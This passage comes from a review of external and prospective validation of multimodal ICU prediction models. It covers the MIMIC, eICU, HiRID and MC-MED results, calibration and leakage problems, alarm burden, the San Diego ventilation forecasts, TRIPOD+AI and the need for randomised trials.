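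Most of the 86 studies that Yang and colleagues reviewed used a random split or cross-validation. Two split the data by time, and only eight tested a model externally.

### Why public data seldom test the whole model

The large public databases from other hospitals lack the images and full clinical notes that multimodal models use. eICU-CRD (eICU) has no images and only short text entries. HiRID, a database of more than 33,000 ICU patients at the University Hospital of Bern in Switzerland, has neither chest radiographs nor clinical notes. Researchers who trained a model on records, notes and images from Boston therefore have to leave out the notes and images when testing it on these patients, so they test only the part of the model that processes structured records.

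*Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU* combines measurements with radiology reports and proposes eICU for future external validation, but eICU has no radiology reports.

Ismukhamedova and colleagues ran an external test on ICU patients from MC-MED, a database of emergency visits at Stanford, and state that the database supplied neither electrocardiogram (ECG) measurements nor notes. However, *MedM2T* (2025) used ECG waveforms and radiology reports from 18,341 MC-MED visits. Both accounts may be right about ECGs, because the database could include waveforms without the machine's printed summary of them. But the text that Ismukhamedova and colleagues used in Boston was radiology reports, so they could probably have tested their text model on some of the MC-MED patients.

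### A Boston mortality model in later years and other hospitals

In *Development and external validation of a multimodal artificial intelligence mortality prediction model*, Mamandipoor, Hsu and colleagues (2025) used data from the first 24 hours of an ICU stay to predict death later in the hospital stay, excluding ICU stays shorter than 24 hours. For the external tests, they trained a model on structured records from MIMIC patients admitted before 2019 and tested it on MIMIC patients from 2020 to 2022, on HiRID and on eICU. They also tested it separately at eight eICU hospitals, each with more than 2,500 ICU stays. The table includes the hospitals with the lowest and highest AUROC.

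| Test patients | AUROC | AUPRC | Positive predictive value | Alarms per death found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV, random split | 0.921 | 0.518 | 31% | 3.3 |
| MIMIC-IV, 2020–2022 | 0.923 | 0.539 | 37% | 2.7 |
| HiRID | 0.890 | 0.480 | 29% | 3.4 |
| eICU, all hospitals | 0.865 | 0.344 | 16% | 6.3 |
| eICU, lowest-scoring hospital | 0.841 | 0.307 | 16% | 6.1 |
| eICU, highest-scoring hospital | 0.921 | 0.474 | 22% | 4.6 |

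The model ranked Boston patients as well during the COVID-19 pandemic as before it, which is a demanding temporal test. It performed less well in other hospitals. In eICU, its AUROC fell by only 0.056, but the number of alarms for each death found nearly doubled. This was mainly because the model flagged 23% of eICU survivors, compared with 13% in Boston. The lower death rate in eICU (5.2%, against 6.3% in MIMIC-IV) explains only a small part of the increase.

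The model's performance also differs between hospitals in eICU. The 95% intervals for the lowest-scoring hospital (0.808 to 0.872) and the highest-scoring one (0.902 to 0.938) do not overlap. A hospital that wants to use the model can't assume that the model will match its eICU average there.

These alarm figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers appear to have reset the threshold for each test set using that set's outcomes. A hospital can't do this, since it has to choose its threshold before it knows who will die. The threshold was meant to give 80% sensitivity, and the sensitivity implied by the published scores is close to 80% on each of the four main test sets. Across the eight eICU hospitals, the implied sensitivity ranged from about 78% to 90%.

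The predicted probabilities were also unusable without correction. In eICU, the Brier score was 0.178, worse than the 0.049 that would have come from predicting the average risk of 5.2% for everyone. Mamandipoor and colleagues oversampled deaths and also gave them more weight in the training loss, which raises every predicted risk. Recalibration could remove much of this error, but it would need outcomes from the new hospital.

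They tested notes and images only in Boston, on 9,881 MIMIC-IV stays that had both:

| Inputs | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics and long-term illnesses | 0.718 | 0.222 |
| Chest radiographs | 0.758 | 0.252 |
| Notes | 0.773 | 0.288 |
| Measurements, drugs and treatments | 0.874 | 0.434 |
| All of these | 0.891 | 0.482 |

According to the paper's abstract, the notes and images produced the rise from 0.87 to 0.89. But the model with all inputs also used age, sex and long-term illnesses, which the 0.874 baseline lacked. Across all MIMIC-IV stays, adding only those items to the measurements raised the AUPRC by 0.045, almost as much as the 0.048 gained here from all the added inputs. The cohorts differ, so the notes and images may have helped, but the published comparison cannot show that they did.

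### What breaks when a model moves

Ismukhamedova and colleagues tested their six-hour mortality models on three other databases without retraining them. The table shows results for the records-only version, which predicts death in hospital within 30 days. The last two columns give the average predicted risk minus the observed death rate, in percentage points, so a positive number means the model predicted too many deaths.

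| Test patients | Number | Death rate | AUROC | Gap, all patients | Gap, highest-risk tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | 9,806 | 10.6% | 0.897 | −0.5 | −3.0 |
| HiRID | 33,666 | 6.1% | 0.833 | −1.8 | −5.1 |
| MC-MED | 2,575 | 10.0% | 0.774 | +1.6 | +16.7 |
| eICU | 138,868 | 9.2% | 0.727 | +1.9 | +9.2 |

In every cohort, the average gap between predicted and observed risk is below 2 points, but the errors are much larger among the patients for whom an alarm would sound. At Stanford, the predicted risk in this group was nearly 17 points too high. Temperature scaling fitted in Boston did not solve the problem, and in eICU it raised the expected calibration error from 0.029 to 0.036.

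Much of the loss of performance in eICU probably came from missing inputs. The researchers could rebuild only 18.4% of the model's input columns there and filled the rest with averages from the Boston training data. The remaining inputs may also mean something different in another hospital. In Boston, a simple model given only how often staff had recorded each item, without the values, reached an AUROC of 0.790. Charting habits vary between hospitals, so this part of the signal is likely to transfer poorly.

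A small programming inconsistency lowered performance even more. In an earlier version, the researchers replaced missing values with zero during training but with the training average during the external test. The AUROC in eICU was 0.594, compared with 0.727 when they used the average for both. The mistake produced no error message and did not affect the Boston scores, so the lower eICU score looked like a real difference between hospitals.

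Leakage can also inflate a model's results at an external hospital. At Stanford, the model's AUROC for death within 48 hours was 0.942 when its inputs included total length of stay, which is known only after the stay ends, and 0.784 without that input. An external test does not expose this leakage if it uses the same input.

The external score from a single training run can also be misleading. Variation between runs was about eight times larger in HiRID than in Boston. The five versions of the model, trained on different modalities, all received only structured records in HiRID. Their AUROCs there ranged from 0.802 to 0.833, but were nearly identical in Boston. Regrouping the training runs that made up each version changed the scores by about as much, so the range is not evidence for or against any modality.

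A severity score that a hospital already has may predict better than an imported model. eICU contains predictions from one established score, APACHE IVa. Among 113,127 stays with such a prediction, APACHE IVa had an AUROC of 0.871 and the Boston model had 0.721. APACHE IVa had the advantage of using 24 hours of data instead of six, but a hospital that already has the score would gain little from replacing it at the 24-hour mark.

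The extra 18 hours may also help explain why Mamandipoor and colleagues' model did so much better in eICU (0.865 against 0.727). They also matched variable names and units across the databases and excluded everyone who died on the first day. They did not separate these effects, but careful matching of the inputs probably explains much of the difference.

### External tests that include images or text

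Outside intensive care, Zhang and colleagues tested their combinations of CT scans and health records on new groups of patients. For deaths after a blood clot in the lung, the AUROC of the best fusion model fell from 0.862 to 0.743 and that of the scan-only model from 0.837 to 0.710, so fusion kept its lead of about 0.03 although both models became much worse. For major cardiac events, the best fusion model led the scan-only model by 0.054 in the original patient group (0.796 against 0.742), but by only 0.006 among emergency patients who had chest scans for non-cardiac reasons (0.731 against 0.725). An advantage from fusion in one group of patients may therefore not hold in another.

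The external test for blood clots had only 435 scans, and 19% of the patients died within a year. The paper gives intervals of about ±0.01 for those AUROCs, but the Hanley–McNeil formula gives about ±0.065 for each. The lead of 0.03 may be due to chance, even after accounting for both models having scored the same patients.

An image model can transfer well to a different hospital system. In *Domain Shift Analysis in Chest Radiographs Classification in a Veterans Healthcare Administration*, Chandrashekar, Goethert and colleagues (2024) took a network trained on MIMIC-CXR and tested it on 259,361 radiographs of outpatients at the Boston Veterans Affairs service. These patients were 93% men and less acutely ill than those in MIMIC. The network lost little accuracy on 13 of its 14 labels.

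The same study shows that differences in labelling can look like differences between hospitals. For the same images and predictions, the network's AUROC for an enlarged heart was 0.862 when one program extracted the labels from the veterans' reports and 0.753 when another did. Researchers who use different labelling software at the second hospital could easily blame the model for such a gap.

Models that use text have also been tested externally. *Development and external validation of a detection model to retrospectively identify patients* describes a model that combines structured records with radiology reports and clinical notes to find cases of acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure. Doctors judged which patients had the condition in both the training cohort and an external one. The model identifies past cases and does not forecast new ones, so its developers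 did not face the difficult problem of determining which notes existed at prediction time.

### A prospective test of ventilation forecasts

A prospective test applies a finished model to patients as they arrive, before anyone knows their outcomes. Lu and Nemati tested their gated model this way. It estimates whether an ICU patient will need invasive mechanical ventilation within 24 hours. In this treatment, a machine breathes for the patient through a tube in the windpipe.

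The researchers developed the model on 17,167 stays at UC San Diego Health from 2016 to 2023. The prospective test ran from October 2024 to May 2025 in two medical ICUs of the same health system, so it covered a new period but not a new institution. The researchers excluded patients already on a ventilator when they entered the ICU and those with a do-not-resuscitate order. The model made predictions every hour, starting four hours after admission. It used the patient's latest radiograph, which could come from another department if taken in the previous 72 hours. The multimodal test excluded patients with no such image.

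Lu and Nemati compared the model with doctors and with Vent.io, a model that uses only structured records. They collected 247 assessments in which a doctor judged whether a patient would need a breathing tube within 24 hours. Fourteen of these patients (5.7%) did. The doctors predicted 12 intubations and were right about three. Their median confidence was 8 out of 10.

The gated model had two versions, with radiographs processed by different image encoders, REMEDIS and MedInsight.

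| Predictor | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value | Alarms per true case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | – | 21% | 96% | 25% | 4.0 |
| Vent.io (records only) | 0.752 | 74% | 37% | 14% | 7.2 |
| Gated model, REMEDIS | 0.860 | 39% | 83% | 24% | 4.1 |
| Gated model, MedInsight | 0.858 | 30% | 91% | 32% | 3.1 |

The sample is too small to support Lu and Nemati's conclusion that the gated model was substantially more sensitive than the doctors. The doctors found three of 14 cases, so the exact 95% interval for their sensitivity is about 5% to 51%.

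The models' sensitivities of 39.1%, 30.4% and 73.9% also do not fit the 14 cases, because no whole number of patients out of 14 gives any of them. All three fit 23 cases, of which the models found 9, 7 and 17. The other scores imply about 166 patients who did not need ventilation, which makes the total about 189 instead of 247. Excluding patients without radiographs could explain the smaller total, but not the rise from 14 to 23 ventilated patients. The paper does not explain the difference. With these counts, the 95% interval for the REMEDIS version's sensitivity is about 20% to 62%, which covers most of the doctors' interval.

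The doctors and the models also had different false alarm rates. Doctors wrongly predicted intubation for 4% of the patients who did not need it, and the REMEDIS version did so for 17%. A model can find more cases by raising more alarms, so a fairer comparison would set its threshold to match the doctors' 4% rate and then count the cases it found. In the five studies of this kind that Yang and colleagues summarise, multimodal models had overall AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.84 and clinicians 0.79 to 0.82, a much smaller difference than the sensitivities here suggest.

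The REMEDIS version was less sensitive than Vent.io but more specific. By the reconstructed counts, it gave 77 fewer false alarms but missed eight more patients who needed a ventilator, so it avoided nearly ten false alarms for each additional miss. At these thresholds, Vent.io would suit a unit willing to accept more than ten false alarms to find one more such patient, despite its lower AUROC.

Both versions of the gated model found fewer cases than intended, even within one health system. Lu and Nemati had chosen thresholds on earlier patients to find about 60% of cases, but the two versions found 39% and 30% in later patients. Chance could just about explain the first shortfall, but not the second.

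### Whether the images produced the gain

The gated model's AUROC of 0.860 is 0.108 higher than Vent.io's. If the counts of 23 cases and 166 others are right, the Hanley–McNeil formula gives an uncertainty of about ±0.10 for the gated model and ±0.12 for Vent.io. Both models scored the same patients, so the uncertainty of the difference depends on how strongly the two AUROCs are correlated. It would be ±0.09 with a correlation of 0.7, which would put the gain above zero, but ±0.11 with a correlation of 0.5, in which case the gain could be zero.

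A real gain could still come from additional training rather than the radiographs. Lu and Nemati started with Vent.io's trained weights and continued training the whole network on the San Diego stays, so the gated model had both images and additional training that Vent.io lacked. The prospective comparison does not include a records-only model with the same additional training.

The test on past patients included a records-only model trained on the same cohort. It had an AUROC of 0.757, compared with 0.711 for an image-only model and 0.833 for the gated model, which used both inputs. This is evidence that the images helped. However, the attention-based model reached only 0.776 with the same two inputs, so most of the gated model's 0.076 gain over the records-only model depended on how the researchers built and trained the network. The images probably contributed to the prospective result,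 but we don't know how much of the 0.108 difference is due to them. Running the retrained records-only model on the same prospective patients would show this.

### Alarms per true case

The number of alarms per true case is 1 divided by the positive predictive value, so it too depends on how common the outcome is. About 12% of patients in the models' part of the San Diego test needed a ventilator, compared with 5.7% in the doctors' part. If the models kept the same sensitivity and specificity at a rate of 5.7%, Vent.io would sound about 15 alarms per true case, the REMEDIS version eight and the MedInsight version six. The doctors' figure of four would then be the lowest, although they found the fewest cases.

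A model that flags most patients gives staff little help in deciding whom to see first. Vent.io flagged about 65% of the patients in the test, which would be 13 patients in a full 20-bed unit. The REMEDIS version flagged 20%, which would be four.

*RMS*, a monitoring system for respiratory failure, shows that a lower alarm burden is possible. It detected 80% of events with a precision of 45%, or about 2.2 alarms per true event, and predicted 65% of events more than ten hours ahead. The researchers also validated it in an external ICU. It predicts low blood oxygen rather than the start of ventilation, so its figures aren't directly comparable with those from San Diego.

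A model can need many more alarms to find the same share of deaths when it is used in other hospitals. To find 90% of deaths within 30 days, the model of Ismukhamedova and colleagues had to flag 37% of patients in Boston, or about four for each death found. In eICU it had to flag 75%, or about nine for each death found. If a hospital limited alarms to the 10% of patients at highest predicted risk, the model would find 52% of deaths in Boston, with about two alarms for each death found, and 34% in eICU, with about three.

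All these figures count each patient or stay only once. A model that updates every hour could sound 24 alarms a day for one patient whose score remains above the threshold. To estimate the workload, researchers need to state how long an alarm is silenced after a nurse responds, and to report alarms per bed per day.

### What TRIPOD+AI asks for

TRIPOD+AI is a 27-item checklist for reporting studies that develop or test clinical prediction models, whether the models use traditional statistics or machine learning. It replaced the 2015 TRIPOD checklist in 2024.

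Under the checklist, authors should state who will use the model and for what decision, where and when the data were collected, and which patients they included. They should define the outcome and the inputs, including the time of each measurement, and justify the sample size. They should also explain how they handled missing values, divided the data, tuned the model and corrected for rare outcomes. The results should include the number of patients and outcomes in each analysis, measures of ranking and calibration with confidence intervals, and performance in important patient groups. Authors should also describe how the test patients differ from the training patients, what users should do when an input is missing or of poor quality, and whether others can obtain the data and code.

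Several of these items would have helped readers of the ventilation study. A count of patients and outcomes for each predictor would have explained the 14 and 23 cases, and confidence intervals would have shown how imprecisely the test measured sensitivity.

Few researchers report using such checklists. Of the 86 studies in the review by Yang and colleagues, two mention following TRIPOD and one mentions following TRIPOD+AI, although many of the studies are older than TRIPOD+AI, which was published in 2024. Thirty-four share their code. These checklists improve reporting but not the model, so researchers could satisfy every item by fully reporting a model with leaking inputs.

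### Deployment, authorisation and randomised trials

Hospitals usually first run a new model in silent mode, with its predictions hidden from staff, to test its data connections and accuracy. Lam, Lu and Shashikumar (2024) connected Vent.io, the records-only model, to live records at UC San Diego and evaluated it in silent mode for one month (*Development, deployment, and continuous monitoring of a machine learning model*).

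A system that combines records with text has also run on live data there. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes COMPOSER-LLM, which predicts sepsis. A model first calculates a risk score. If the score is between 0.5 and 0.75, where the prediction is uncertain, a language model extracts signs and symptoms from the notes to help decide whether sepsis is the likely cause. The language model had to run only about ten times a day, and the notes never left the hospital's secure cloud. The system is multimodal in the broad sense, but it doesn't use images.

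Among the studies discussed here of models that combine records with radiographs in intensive care, the San Diego ventilation study came closest to bedside use. It measured the accuracy of predictions, not their effect on treatment or survival. Neither Lu and Nemati nor Mamandipoor and colleagues report that a regulator has authorised their model. Regulators may have authorised other multimodal predictors for intensive care, since research papers are a poor guide to commercial products.

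Randomised trials provide even less evidence. Yang and colleagues found only four prospective studies, plus three that added a prospective test to a model built on past records, and they have no category for randomised trials. *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care* (Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho, 2026) reviews randomised trials of systems meant to influence decisions in real time. It describes their clinical impact as uncertain because most research concerns building models rather than testing them prospectively. The review covers computerised decision support in general, so a successful trial of, for example, an automatic reminder would not show that models combining records and images work.

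A trial is necessary to show whether an accurate model helps patients, because doctors may ignore a correct alarm or respond with a treatment that doesn't help. Comparing deaths before and after a hospital installs the model is unreliable, since staffing, patients and treatments change over the same period. Randomly assigning wards or hospitals to use the model avoids this problem. It works better than randomly assigning individual patients, because doctors who see alarms for some patients may treat the others differently too.

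Trials that test whether a prediction model reduces deaths have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 10% to 9%, researchers would need about 13,500 patients in each group, and more if they randomised whole wards. Trials can be smaller if they measure a more common event or the time to treatment, but earlier treatment does not always save lives.

A trial comparing a multimodal model with usual care would also not show whether the extra modality was worthwhile, because a records-only alarm might have produced the same benefit. To find out, researchers would have to randomise wards between the two kinds of alarm. The difference in outcomes would probably be even smaller, so the trial would need to be even larger.
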